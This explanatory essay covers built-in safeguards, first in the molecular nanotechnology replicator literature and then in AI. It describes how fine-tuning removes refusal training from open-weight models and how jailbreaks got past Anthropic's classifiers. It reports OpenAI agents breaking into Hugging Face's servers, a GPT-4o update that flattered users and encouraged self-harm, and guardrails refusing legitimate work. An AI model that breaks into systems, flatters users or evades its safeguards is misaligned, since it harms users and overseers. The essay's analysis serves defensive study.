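# Built-in Safeguards for Powerful Technologies, and the Problem of Those Who Leave Them Out

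## What built-in safeguards are and how they come to be missing

A built-in safeguard is a feature of a technology's design that prevents or limits harm. Since the 1980s, some engineers have hoped that such features could keep even very powerful technologies safe when a great many people have them. They first had in mind a proposed kind of molecular manufacturing, and more recently artificial intelligence. Critics reply that once many people can build or copy such a technology, some will omit or remove the safeguards, and that if the technology is dangerous enough, a few such people could do enormous harm.

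Cars illustrate the difference between built-in safeguards and other kinds. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, noted in its 2000 safety guidelines that people still abuse cars, and that society has responded with safer vehicles, laws that hold drivers to account and compulsory insurance. Only the safer vehicle is a built-in safeguard, because features such as airbags work even when the driver is drunk. A speed limit works only on drivers who respect it or fear the fine.

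A licence, like the speed limit, depends on the user's compliance, so it is not a built-in safeguard. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) notes that Meta attaches restrictive conditions to its Llama models, but nothing in the software enforces them. The conditions may not even reach the next user. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) warns that when people alter a model and upload their own version, the original restrictions do not reliably carry over.

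The word "safeguard" alone is broader. Bengio and colleagues use it for any protective measure meant to prevent an AI system from causing harm, which would include a company's monitoring of its customers. Built-in safeguards are attractive because they keep working even where nobody obeys or enforces the rules. But they have to be present to work, and the people with the least respect for rules are also the most likely to remove them.

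### Molecular nanotechnology and the replicator

Molecular nanotechnology is a proposed way of making products of any size under program control and with molecular precision. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, observed that the word "nanotechnology" also covers carbon nanotubes and scanning tunnelling microscopes, though neither allows anyone to program the manufacture of a large object.

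The engineer Eric Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) introduced a wide public to the idea and to the worry about replicators, machines that can copy themselves. The proposed molecular kind would be about as small as a bacterium. Their number would double with each round of copying, so a modest stock would soon become a vast one. That would be very useful in a factory, but in the open, a replicator able to feed on ordinary organic matter could in the worst case consume the biosphere, a scenario that people came to call "grey goo".

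No such replicator exists, though simpler self-copying machines do. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, traces simple mechanical examples to the 1950s and self-replicating software to the 1960s, and mentions laboratory replicators made of LEGO. None of these is a molecular machine that could copy itself from materials it finds in its environment. *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004) reports that Drexler came to believe that the laws of physics allow runaway replicators but the tools of the time could not build them, and that molecular manufacturing does not need self-replicating machines.

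The literature on molecular-scale replicators is useful here, although nobody has built one, because its writers worked this problem out first. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* credits *Engines of Creation* with the first discussion of safeguards for such replicators, decades before anyone had to decide whether to put a capable AI model on the internet. *Unbounding the Future* (1991), a popular book by Drexler, Chris Peterson and Gayle Pergamit that is now on the Foresight Institute's website, was early to separate accidents from abuse. It answers with a clear yes when it asks whether fallible people of goodwill could use nanotechnology in a way that reduces risk to others. It offers only "an apprehensive maybe" on whether anyone could keep the peace once people set out to do harm.

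### Model weights, open and closed

A present-day AI model consists largely of numbers called weights, often many billions of them, which determine how it turns what a user types into a reply. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WXXI News, 2026) compares them to the knobs and dials of a machine. Training sets the weights by adjusting them repeatedly as the model works through examples. The model's knowledge and its habit of refusing certain requests are both stored in the weights rather than written in by hand, so anyone who can change the weights can change both.

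The usual way to change a finished AI model is fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of data. Most fine-tuning is legitimate. A firm might fine-tune a model to draft legal documents, or a university might adapt one to a minority language that the original developer neglected. Fine-tuning costs far less than training a model from scratch, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars for the leading models.

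A closed model runs on the computers of its developer or a licensed host, and users can reach it only through that service. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, run them on their own machines and alter them. Open-weight is not quite the same as open source, since most developers who publish weights keep their training data and training code private. Some companies offer a middle option, letting customers fine-tune a closed model through the service without giving them the weights. Bengio and colleagues estimate that the best open-weight models are less than a year behind the best closed ones.

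Closed and open-weight models differ most in what happens when something goes wrong. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Because every user reached the model through OpenAI's service, OpenAI could remove the faulty version for everyone by restoring the earlier one. OpenAI later released gpt-oss-120b with open weights, and people now download it more than three million times a month. If that model had shown the same fault, OpenAI could have published a corrected version and asked people to switch, but it could not have changed the copies already on their machines.

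Hosting sites can take a model down, which hinders casual users, but anyone who saved a copy still has it and can post it elsewhere. A developer can therefore release a closed model's weights at any time but cannot undo the release. This means the safeguards in an open-weight model have to be good enough on the day of release to withstand removal methods that people may not invent until years later.

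### Blocking, absence and dependence

Safeguards work in different ways, and the differences matter a good deal once somebody wants the safeguard gone.

Some safeguards block the use of a dangerous ability that the system still has. A speed limiter, for example, keeps a delivery van below the speed its engine could reach. The nanotechnology example is a replicator with an internal clock that shuts it off after a set time. *Unbounding the Future* harshly criticizes this design, comparing it to wiring a house with dynamite and relying on a safety catch on the trigger. If the house blows up, the fault lies with whoever installed the dynamite. Most of the familiar safeguards in AI work by blocking. Developers train a model to refuse harmful requests, and many add filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A model that refuses to give the recipe for a nerve agent may well contain the recipe,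 which is why users can sometimes extract such information with a cleverly worded prompt.

Another kind of safeguard works by absence. The makers leave the dangerous ability out, as they do when they give children's scissors rounded ends. Drexler's version was the limited assembler, a molecular manufacturing device that would make approved products in quantity but could not copy itself, and neither could anything it produced. In AI, *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) tested filtering dangerous material out of the data before training, so that the model never learned it. Tse and colleagues point out that nobody downstream can reactivate a capability the model never acquired. However, the model may still be able to use a dangerous fact it never learned if someone supplies it in the prompt or through a search tool.

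The remaining way to build in a safeguard is to make the system depend on something that another party supplies and can withhold, like a hire scooter that stays locked until the company's server releases it. For nanotechnology, the proposal was a replicator that runs on an artificial chemical not found in nature. *Unbounding the Future* argues that such a machine could no more escape and breed than a car could go feral and refuel itself from tree sap. Closed AI models are probably the most widely used example of this safeguard. Every request passes through the company's computers, and the company can stop answering. CBS News reports, in *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, that Anthropic found people using its Claude models in ways that could support the development of biological weapons, and banned the accounts. This safeguard works only while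 the weights stay with the company. A thief who copied them would no longer need the company, although Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case of such a theft up to December 2025.

Real systems mix blocking, dependence and absence, and the categories overlap a little. A replicator that needs artificial fuel is an example of dependence, but it also lacks the ability to forage, which could count as absence. A practical test is to ask what a determined person would have to do to defeat the safeguard. They would have to remove an obstacle to defeat blocking, find another source of supply to defeat dependence, or create the missing ability to defeat absence. Creating the ability is usually hardest, though how hard depends on how much of the rest of the system they already have.

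### Omission, removal and erosion

A safeguard can be missing through omission, meaning that nobody put it in. For example, someone trains a model without teaching it to refuse anything, or designs a replicator that feeds on common natural compounds. Making safeguards hard to remove doesn't prevent omission. The barrier is the difficulty of building the whole system, which is still very great for a leading AI model.

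Removal means taking a safeguard off a system that had one. It requires only a copy of the system, and copies of open-weight models are free. Anyone who runs a model themselves can easily switch off a filter that sits outside it. Refusals trained into the weights take more effort to remove, but Casper and colleagues conclude that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, and that designers can at most hope to make the work burdensome. Removal therefore lets many people produce a system without safeguards, which otherwise only a rich organisation could do.

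Safeguards can also weaken without anyone intending it. Tse and colleagues report that fine-tuning a model on ordinary, harmless data can reduce its tendency to refuse, so a business that adapts a model for customer service may make it less safe without knowing. The nanotechnologists had imagined a similar accident, in which a replicator makes a copy of itself with a defective clock and the copy never shuts off.

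### Who leaves them out

Erosion happens mostly because people who have no objection to a safeguard carelessly lose it or forget it. They fine-tune a model without testing it afterwards, or keep running an old version after the developer has published a fix. Many of them would keep the safeguard if good tools and clear instructions made it easy.

The competitor knows what the safeguard does and leaves it out to save time or money. A developer might be tempted to skip filtering training data, for example. Casper and colleagues describe a filtering method that took less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model, but it also removed many harmless documents. A developer who filters badly may discover the mistake only at the end of a long training run and have to start again. A rival who skips filtering gets to market sooner. If enough developers cut precautions because others have,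 the result is what economists call a race to the bottom.

Some people object to the safeguard itself, and some of them have a strong case. After AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, Hugging Face tried to investigate with leading closed models. CBS News reports that the models' guardrails mistook its reverse engineering for an attack and blocked it, so the company turned to open-weight models instead. Milder cases are common, and WXXI News mentions users who complain that chatbots refuse innocuous requests. Others object on principle. *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, in the Journal of Democracy, presents such models as the one thing that lets activists fight authoritarian rule. That objection is specifically to dependence, since a government can order a company to cut off any service the company is able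 to cut off.

The last group is malicious actors, who want the harm or do not mind it, and they are already active. Modified open-weight image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material, according to Casper and colleagues. Researchers have also found text models fine-tuned specifically for malicious tasks.

No single remedy suits all of these people. A warning label may be enough for the careless but will not deter the malicious. A fine might deter the competitor, while an objector with a legitimate job to do mostly needs a safeguard that makes fewer mistakes. These people also enable one another. Most AI users could not remove the safeguards from a large model and would not try, but Tse and colleagues point out that they do not have to, because one skilled team can do it and publish the result for anyone to download. Thousands of these altered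 models are already on public sites. An objector may have made a given copy for decent reasons, but that does not affect who downloads it.

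## The case for built-in safeguards in nanotechnology

Most of the safeguards that engineers proposed for nanotechnology protect against accidents. Their inventors pictured a laboratory or factory whose staff wanted to avoid disaster, and asked how to design machines that would stay harmless when something broke. The proposals are impressive as protection against accidents, and some would also make the machines cheaper. They would do much less to stop someone who wants to cause a disaster, as several of the inventors admitted.

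### Redundancy and the bridge

A replicator and each of its copies must carry out an enormous number of operations without a dangerous error. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler proposed to make such hardware trustworthy through redundancy, the old engineering practice of including extra parts so that a machine still works when some fail. He used the example of a suspension bridge. The book's web edition flags a mistake in the arithmetic, but the corrected figures still support his point.

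Suppose the bridge needs five cables to stay up. Each cable has a 1 in 365 chance of breaking on any given day, independently of the others, and a crew replaces broken cables daily. A bridge with exactly five cables falls as soon as one breaks, which takes about 73 days on average. A bridge with six falls only if at least two break on the same day. There are 15 ways to pick two cables out of six, so the daily chance is roughly 15 × (1/365)², or about 1 in 9,000, and the bridge lasts about 24 years on average. With ten cables, at least six have to break on the same day. The daily chance is roughly 210 × (1/365)⁶, so the bridge lasts about 30 billion years on average, more than twice the age of the universe.

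Five extra cables greatly improve safety, but only if the cables fail independently. There might also be a 1 in 10,000 chance each day that they all fail together, perhaps because a ship hits the bridge or the whole set came from one bad batch of steel.

| Cables | Average life if cables break only independently | Average life if all can also fail together |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 73 days | 73 days |
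| 6 | 24 years | 13 years |
| 7 | 3,800 years | 27 years |
| 10 | 30 billion years | 27 years |

Cables beyond the seventh add almost nothing to the bridge's life. It lasts about 27 years because a disaster that hits all the cables at once arrives after 10,000 days on average. Drexler recognised that spares don't help if they all have the same flaw, and recommended varying the designs so that one mistake would not affect every part.

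The same arithmetic applies to a replicator with several safeguards. If a fuel restriction and an internal clock are each defective in one copy in a million, for unrelated reasons, both will be defective in about one copy in a trillion. Forty rounds of doubling turn a single replicator into about a trillion, so one copy with both defects could still appear, but a third or fourth independent safeguard would make the odds negligible. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* uses this reasoning to claim that designers could add dozens of safeguards and make the probability of a malfunction as low as they liked.

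That claim is fair for accidental faults, provided the faults are independent. But a builder who wants to leave the safeguards out doesn't need the fuel restriction and the clock to fail by chance in the same copy. A single decision can remove all the safeguards, whether there are two or fifty.

### Sealed labs and limited assemblers

Redundancy helps a machine do what its designer intended. Drexler also wanted some control over what people built, without making every researcher ask a committee for permission. *Engines of Creation* proposed sealed laboratories in which people could build anything they liked, and limited assemblers that would supply everyone else with approved products.

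The sealed assembler lab relies on the small scale of the work. *Unbounding the Future* points out that a cubic micron, a cube a thousandth of a millimetre on each side, has room for millions of molecular components, so a few cubic microns would make a spacious workshop. A wall one centimetre thick around a micron-sized device is like a wall several kilometres thick around a person, and a spark of static electricity is enough to incinerate the device. Inside such a lab a researcher could build even a deliberately dangerous machine, and only information would come out. Someone in Texas could run experiments in a lab in Maine, whose operators would have to keep their customers' work secret and answer to regulators for keeping it contained.

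Regulators would inspect any device that did well in the lab. If it passed, limited assemblers could make it cheaply for anyone who wanted it, and the main cost might be the designer's royalty. Merkle thought regulators should watch self-replication closely, and that machines that couldn't copy themselves, such as the limited assemblers and their products, needed only the ordinary laws on medicines, consumer goods and pollution.

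The scheme was cleverly designed around the expectation that very tight rules would drive people underground. It was meant to give honest researchers and shoppers nearly everything they might want, so that anyone who still insisted on building assemblers outside a sealed lab would be conspicuous.

The arrangement still has two weaknesses. First, a lab that releases only information can still release designs, and a tested design for a dangerous replicator is exactly what a malicious person with an unrestricted assembler would want. Second, limited assemblers can't copy themselves, so more capable machinery has to make them. Even if the public never touched that machinery, somebody would own it, and the safety of the whole arrangement would depend on that owner's honesty and security.

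### Merkle's broadcast architecture

A living cell carries a complete set of plans for making another cell. The self-replicating machines that the mathematician John von Neumann imagined also carried plans for copying themselves, as did Drexler's assembler of 1986. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* notes that a 1980 study for NASA had already shown that such machines don't need to carry their own plans. The study considered a factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself using instructions sent by workers on Earth.

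Merkle applied the idea to molecular machines in 1992. The early version of the design still had a small computer on board. It also had a pressure sensor, which would pick up instructions as sound waves in the surrounding liquid, so that each assembler had to remember only the part of the broadcast that concerned it. By the end of the year Merkle had taken the computer out altogether. What remained was a constructor, little more than an arm and a receiver, and Merkle called such machines "gutless wonders". They would work as follows:

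1. A large, ordinary computer holds the plans and calculates every movement needed to build one constructor.
2. The computer broadcasts those movements one at a time to all the constructors at once.
3. Each constructor obeys the current instruction, which might be to move its arm one nanometre to the left, and waits for the next.
4. By the end of the sequence each constructor has built another. The computer repeats the broadcast, and the number doubles again.
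5. When there are enough constructors, the operator changes the broadcast, and the same machines start to build a useful product.
6. If the broadcast stops, so does all the work.

No constructor ever holds the plans for itself or for the product. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes the replicator as, in effect, a remote-controlled arm that someone guides through building another.

Biology offers a partial precedent. A cell's nucleus sends molecular messages to as many as ten million ribosomes, the small structures that build proteins, and the ribosomes store no plans of their own. In one experiment that Freitas and Merkle describe, a molecule that intercepted a single type of message cut production of the corresponding protein by 98%. The precedent is only partial because a whole cell carries its own DNA and needs no outside broadcaster.

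The related "vitamin architecture" withholds a material instead of information. A vitamin part is a component that the replicator needs but cannot make, named after the vitamins that people must get from food. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* suggests that one molecular assembler might need only acetylene and a single kind of vitamin molecule. Acetylene is an ordinary welding gas, so the vitamin would keep the machine dependent on its suppliers. The company Zyvex proposed a system that needed both materials and information from outside. Its tiny robotic arms would assemble more arms, but only with prefabricated parts, outside power and signals from a computer.

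Freitas and Merkle attribute the safety of both architectures to people's ability to physically separate the replicator from something it needs. These safeguards work well as long as whoever controls the transmitter or the vitamin supply wants them to.

A hostile designer could own the transmitter. Jacobstein (2006), in *Foresight Guidelines for Responsible Nanotechnology Development*, recommended encrypting the broadcast, which would make it harder to hijack other people's constructors but would not stop anyone from building their own. The safeguard would still have some value, because constructors that depend on a criminal's broadcast could make weapons but would stop working outside the transmitter's range, so they could not overrun the biosphere. To get a runaway replicator, the criminal would have to give each constructor its own computer, plans and some way to feed itself. Such a machine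 would be much harder to design than the one Merkle proposed.

### The Foresight Guidelines

In February 1999 the Foresight Institute and the Institute for Molecular Manufacturing brought twelve people, including Drexler, Merkle and Peterson, to Monterey, California, for a weekend workshop on safety rules. They had a precedent in the US National Institutes of Health guidelines on recombinant DNA, which privately funded biologists had followed voluntarily. Version 3.7 of the nanotechnology guidelines appeared in 2000, after further rounds of comment. Bill Joy, a computer scientist who had publicly warned about self-replicating technologies, suggested requiring developers to carry insurance. Freitas and Merkle report that the physicist Freeman Dyson found the guidelines perhaps "a bit too cautious" but noted that the community could relax them later, as biologists had relaxed theirs.

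The basic rule of the Foresight Institute's guidelines is that no artificial replicator should be able to replicate in a natural, uncontrolled environment. Several technical measures support this rule, and they differ a good deal in what they would stop.

The first measure on the list, making replicators completely dependent on a single artificial fuel or on artificial vitamins, protects against escape. A replicator washed down the drain runs out of fuel and stops, even if no one notices the spill. A hostile designer might buy or synthesize the special substance, but it would sustain only the replicators that could reach the supply. To make a replicator that spreads by itself, the designer would have to rework its chemistry so that it could live on something common.

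Making a machine depend on broadcast instructions guards against loss of control, where the machine keeps going after its operators want it to stop. Freitas and Merkle cite BattleBots, a televised contest between armed robots, as an example. Its rules require every robot to cut power to its wheels and weapons within one second of losing the radio signal. A hostile designer could get around the broadcast safeguard by sending other instructions or storing the plans on board.

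Routing a replicator's control signals through the whole device is a precaution against pieces that keep working after it breaks. If a replicator broke in two, a piece with a working arm and its controls might continue on its own. When every signal has to pass through every section, the pieces stop working, just as a string of old-fashioned Christmas lights goes dark when one bulb fails. Someone who wanted the pieces to keep working would give each its own controls. This might not look suspicious, because engineers often build self-contained modules for good reasons.

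A termination date stops machines that people have lost or forgotten. *Unbounding the Future* compared this kind of internal clock to a safety catch on dynamite, and two of the book's authors attended the workshop that recommended it. The book objected to building a replicator that could live in the wild and trusting a clock to contain it. That is consistent with recommending a clock as an extra precaution on a machine that would starve outdoors anyway. A hostile designer could defeat this safeguard by leaving out the clock.

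*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* describes a safeguard for modified plants that is more selective than a clock. Researchers give a tobacco plant a gene that prevents its seeds from germinating, then cross it with a plant carrying another gene that suppresses the first. The offspring breed normally among themselves, but if they cross with ordinary tobacco, the two genes separate and the resulting seeds cannot grow. This keeps the modified plants from spreading their genes to neighbouring plants. Earlier attempts to keep modified crops from crossbreeding had only limited success, which is a reason for caution about safeguards for machines that nobody has built.

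Encryption is mainly meant to prevent replicators from evolving. If a copying mistake slightly changes one part of an ordinary blueprint, the new machine may still work, and if some altered machines copy themselves faster than the originals, they will gradually take over. The guidelines therefore recommend encrypting any blueprint that a replicator carries so that a single copying error turns all of it into nonsense. The faulty copy then can't build anything or pass on the mutation. Encryption wouldn't stop a hostile designer from writing a new blueprint and leaving it unencrypted.

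Encryption can also discourage piracy and the spread of designs to irresponsible people. This use makes it one of the few measures on the list that guard against deliberate misuse, since a thief who stole an encrypted design would still need the key. Dyson liked this idea best, and wondered whether living cells had evolved their own encryption to keep viruses from taking them over.

Finally, the guidelines say that replication systems should generate audit trails. If a batch of replicators turned out to be faulty, its makers could look up where the batch came from, how many copies existed and where they had gone. These records would not stop the replicators, but they would help people stop them sooner. A hostile designer would keep no records or false ones, although a replicator without records might arouse suspicion if all legitimate ones had them.

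A hostile designer can therefore get around every measure on the list, but some are much harder to get around than others. Leaving out the clock, the encryption or the audit trail saves work, but doing without artificial fuel requires inventing a machine that can find and process its own fuel in the wild. The best argument for built-in safeguards in nanotechnology starts from that difficulty.

### Why a safe replicator should be cheaper

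*Unbounding the Future* compares replicators to cars. A car that foraged for fuel in the forest would be very hard to design, would cost more to make than one that runs on petrol, and would have more parts to break down. The same should be true of replicators that forage. An industrial replicator, made as simply as possible, would float in a tank of carefully chosen chemicals and need the right ones to work, just as a car needs the right fuel.

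Merkle explained the comparison at Foresight's first nanotechnology conference. A bacterium makes all twenty amino acids and many other compounds for itself, which requires an elaborate set of enzymes. It needs this versatility because it would die if it could not adapt to a hostile world. In a factory, where the owner delivers every part, the same abilities would take extra time and energy and create unnecessary waste, so a rigid machine that depends on supplied parts would cost less than a versatile one.

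If this is right, competition would make replicators safer, although it normally tempts manufacturers in a hurry to leave safeguards out. The manufacturer who cut costs the most would end up with a replicator that couldn't survive outside its tank, so safety wouldn't depend on public spirit or inspections.

The argument also implies that a runaway replicator is unlikely to arise by accident. Accidents can make machines crash or explode, but they do not give them complicated new abilities. Turning a factory replicator into a wild one would take a long research programme aimed at doing so. This is the basis for the book's complaint about dynamite in the house, which someone would have had to install at great expense.

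Later writers went further and dropped the replicators. *Unbounding the Future* described a factory, in a scenario called Desert Rose Industries, that could expand without containing any self-replicating machine. Jacobstein cites a 2004 paper by Drexler and Chris Phoenix that reached a similar conclusion, and describes factories in which specialized machines pass small parts to others that join them into larger ones. A machine taken out of such a factory would be as inert as a light bulb out of its socket.

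This argument is strong, probably the strongest in the literature on safe replicators, but it rests on analogy. Nobody has built either kind of replicator, so nobody has compared how much machinery each needs. Bacteria need a great deal of machinery to forage, but they also show that a foraging replicator is possible and can be very small.

Merkle's own 1992 specification raises a further difficulty. He expected early assemblers to depend almost completely on their feedstock, but later ones to make some of those compounds internally wherever that was cheaper than buying them. Cost would then push some designs towards greater self-sufficiency. Most would presumably still fall well short of a machine that could live on leaves, but nobody can rely on economics alone to keep assemblers dependent on an essential compound supplied from outside. *Unbounding the Future* also calls for a firm design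 rule against any replicator that can use an abundant natural compound as fuel.

Outdoor work is another possible exception, because a machine that cleans up polluted soil has to function in nature. The book's answer is to build such machines in a factory and spread them where they are needed, so that they never have to copy themselves. This seems right for most jobs. Jacobstein, however, thought that replicating systems might be useful under controlled conditions for medicine, environmental monitoring and security, and might be needed for a rapid response to attacks or natural disasters. Those systems would still depend on outside instructions or materials, but they would be closer to the dangerous kind than anything in a factory tank.

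The cost argument gives people who want a replicator because it is wild no reason to choose the cheap design, since that design doesn't benefit them. It does show that their project would be difficult, which is real protection, at least at first. *Unbounding the Future* calls the incentive to build a wild replicator negligible, even for an army. Yet the same chapter lists programmable "germs", some able to replicate, among the weapons that nanotechnology might produce. The book also predicts that the work will get easier as designs for more components become available.

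### The restricted nanofactory

If factories replace swarms of floating assemblers, the main risks, according to Jacobstein, come from what the factories make rather than from the machinery itself. The factories could produce huge quantities of cheap conventional weapons, and even a fuel restriction that worked perfectly would not prevent this.

In *Safe Utilization of Advanced Nanotechnology* (2003), Chris Phoenix and Mike Treder, founders of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology, proposed building molecular manufacturing around a nanofactory, a self-contained machine that could sit in a home or a village and would be far too big to drift away on the wind. A central authority would control what each factory could produce and could also collect royalties for designers. To avoid stifling invention, they suggested design software that would let people invent freely within built-in limits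 on what their inventions could do.

The limited assembler and the restricted nanofactory are both meant to give the public cheap goods without the means to make dangerous ones. A limited assembler lacks the ability to copy itself, whereas a general-purpose nanofactory would be physically able to make a very wide range of things, including forbidden ones. Its restrictions would have to stop people from making the forbidden ones. The protection therefore depends on how well those restrictions hold up against someone who may own the factory and have years to work on breaking them.

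A single breach could also matter a great deal, because someone who got past the restrictions on one factory might use it to make the parts of an unrestricted one and give copies to friends. The makers could try to prevent this by fitting locks that are very hard to defeat, or by requiring each factory to get outside approval before it makes anything. If approval is required, the system's safety depends on the authority that grants it. People who distrust governments or companies might reasonably worry about giving one body a veto over most of the world's manufacturing.

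Phoenix and Treder's proposal is more realistic than most about what people would want from the technology. Nearly all households would like a machine that makes shoes, medicines and spare parts from cheap chemicals, while few have a use for a bacterium-sized replicator. If the restricted version met that demand, most owners would have little reason to tamper with it, though it would still have to withstand tampering by the few who tried.

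### When the design is not enough

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* makes the most confident claim for technical safeguards, that replicators can be "inherently safe". Freitas and Merkle use the phrase for a replicator that, by design, cannot survive mutation or evolve, and that does not compete with living things for resources or use them as raw material. Their assembler would get its carbon from simple hydrocarbons such as acetylene or butane, so it would not need plants or animals. They also listed 137 properties that can vary between replicator designs, and Jacobstein describes each as a possible place to add a control.

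The claim is plausible for the type of machine it describes, since a replicator with no plans, no computer and no natural food would have great trouble escaping. But a safe design does not prevent anyone from building an unsafe one, as Freitas and Merkle acknowledged. They concluded that nobody should design or build replicators that are not inherently safe, and that the law should prohibit such machines, with sanctions within and between countries. They looked to defences modelled on those against harmful organisms to deal with individual lawbreakers and rogue states.

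That is a considerable concession from two of the engineers who had done most to develop the safeguards. Nobody needs a law against foraging cars, because no manufacturer would bother to sell one. Freitas and Merkle wanted a law against foraging replicators because they could imagine someone building one despite the cost.

The Foresight guidelines had already proposed that developers who refused to follow responsible principles should lose access to intellectual property, technology and markets where possible, and that insurers should give discounts to those who complied. These measures can influence a company that wants customers but have little effect on a group that does not plan to sell anything. The guidelines also conceded that even a 99.99% effective ban would leave the technology to the remaining 0.01%.

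By 2006 the guidelines were more explicit about the limits of design. Jacobstein wrote that non-autonomous replicators, which depend on outside instructions or supplies, could be arbitrarily safe in the hands of responsible organisations with good quality control. But determined and sophisticated terrorists might, with considerable difficulty, engineer such systems to replicate on their own in the natural environment. Jacobstein thought such terrorists could get around most embedded controls, and that stopping them might require active monitoring and an artificial "immune system" to find and disable the replicators.

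## The case for built-in safeguards in AI

In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler suggested that an AI system could contain parts that reject actions on ethical grounds, as a conscience does. Developers now build something similar in several layers. They choose the training data, train the model to refuse some requests, screen inputs and outputs with separate programs, monitor the accounts that use the model, and keep the weights private. Unlike a conscience, most of the layers that work best would stay behind on the company's computers if someone stole the weights.

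### Training data and refusals

The earliest safeguard is filtering the training data, as O'Brien and colleagues did, so that the model never learns from the removed material. Only the developer can do this, and changing the decision later may mean training the model again.

Dangerous knowledge is often useful. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure, which scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A model that knew nothing about toxins would be safer, but much less useful to researchers looking for similar drugs. A company that wants those researchers as customers has a reason to leave the knowledge in and try to block its misuse.

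Developers usually start by training the model to decline harmful requests. This safeguard works by blocking, and it is stored in the model's weights, so the developer controls it only while nobody else has them. It is also fairly weak against people who try to get around it. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) tested several versions of Anthropic's Claude with a sample of prompts that testers had written to extract information about weapons. About 16% of the prompts worked on a version without refusal training, and about 14% worked on a version with it. Adding a separate program to screen requests cut the figure to 2%, and adding another to screen answers cut it to 0.5%.

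Refusal training is more useful than it appears from those numbers. To get past the screening programs, the testers had often changed their questions so much that even a model with no safeguards gave them little of what they wanted. Refusal training presumably stops far more of the people who ask directly. But many people use jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model that get around its safeguards, and a good jailbreak found by one person can work for thousands of others.

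### Constitutional classifiers

The screening programs, called classifiers, are usually smaller AI models that read a conversation and stop it if it looks dangerous. Like refusal training, they work by blocking, but they run alongside the main model, and the company that hosts the service controls them. Anthropic has published unusually detailed results for its own classifiers.

Sharma and colleagues began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of what the model may and may not help with. It might allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas. They then had a model without refusal training write large numbers of permitted and forbidden questions and answers. They translated and reworded these examples, disguised some as known jailbreaks, and trained two classifiers to tell the two kinds apart. One classifier checked each request. The other scored the answer as the model produced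 it and could cut it off mid-sentence. When a new threat appeared, the developer could edit the constitution and retrain the classifiers.

To test a prototype of its classifiers, Anthropic offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning a single method that would get detailed answers to ten forbidden questions. About 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours on it and nobody succeeded, but the prototype also refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which made it unusable as a product. Anthropic then improved the classifiers. In automated tests, 86% of jailbreak attempts succeeded against Claude with refusal training alone, compared with fewer than 5% when the improved classifiers were on. The improved classifiers refused an extra 0.38% of ordinary conversations and added 23.7% to the cost of running the model.

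Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, describes a week-long public contest in which 339 people tried to get the system to answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The system withstood their attempts for five days. By the end of the week, four people had succeeded on all eight questions, one of them with a universal jailbreak. In some ways the contest was easier than a real attack, since an automatic grader showed people when they were succeeding and Anthropic left the classifiers unchanged all week. But the top prize was $20,000, and a government that wanted chemical weapons could spend far more.

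The 2025 classifiers judged requests and answers separately, and attackers learned to make each look innocent by itself. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, tried an "exchange" classifier that reads the two together. This caught more attacks but used 50% more compute, so they added a less compute-intensive classifier to choose which conversations to send to it. In the final design, that first classifier is a probe, a simple calculation on signals the main model already computes as it writes, so it adds almost no compute. The probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system combines both scores to decide whether to block.

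The table compares the designs. An attack counts as a serious vulnerability if it got answers to more than five of eight weapons questions, with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

| Design | Running cost (2025 design = 100) | Serious vulnerabilities per 100,000 attempts | Ordinary traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers, as in 2025 | 100 | 1.9 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 0.9 | 0.038% |
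| Cheap classifier, then exchange classifier | 28 | 0.9 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then exchange classifier | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.050% |

The final design is much cheaper than the old one. Anthropic puts its cost at about 1% of the cost of running the model, so expense is no longer a good reason to leave such a safeguard out. The gain in security is less certain. Testers made 198,000 attempts to break the final design over about 1,700 hours and found one serious vulnerability. At the old design's rate, they would have been expected to find three or four, but even if the final design were no more secure, there would be about a 12% chance of finding one or none.

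In a like-for-like comparison, the new design reduced refusals by about a third, not the 87% Anthropic describes. Anthropic compares the new rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% it reported in 2025, but when Cunningham and colleagues rebuilt the old design for comparison, it refused only 0.073% of traffic.

Paid testing may also make a safeguard look stronger than it is. No one in the bounty programme found a universal jailbreak for the third design in the table, but Cunningham and colleagues mention in a footnote that experts outside the programme did, with automated tools and substantial effort.

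### A wider net

Those classifiers covered a fairly narrow set of questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model so good at finding and exploiting software flaws that the company put much broader classifiers around it. They covered cybersecurity, most of biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival model. When a classifier fired, an older and less capable model answered instead.

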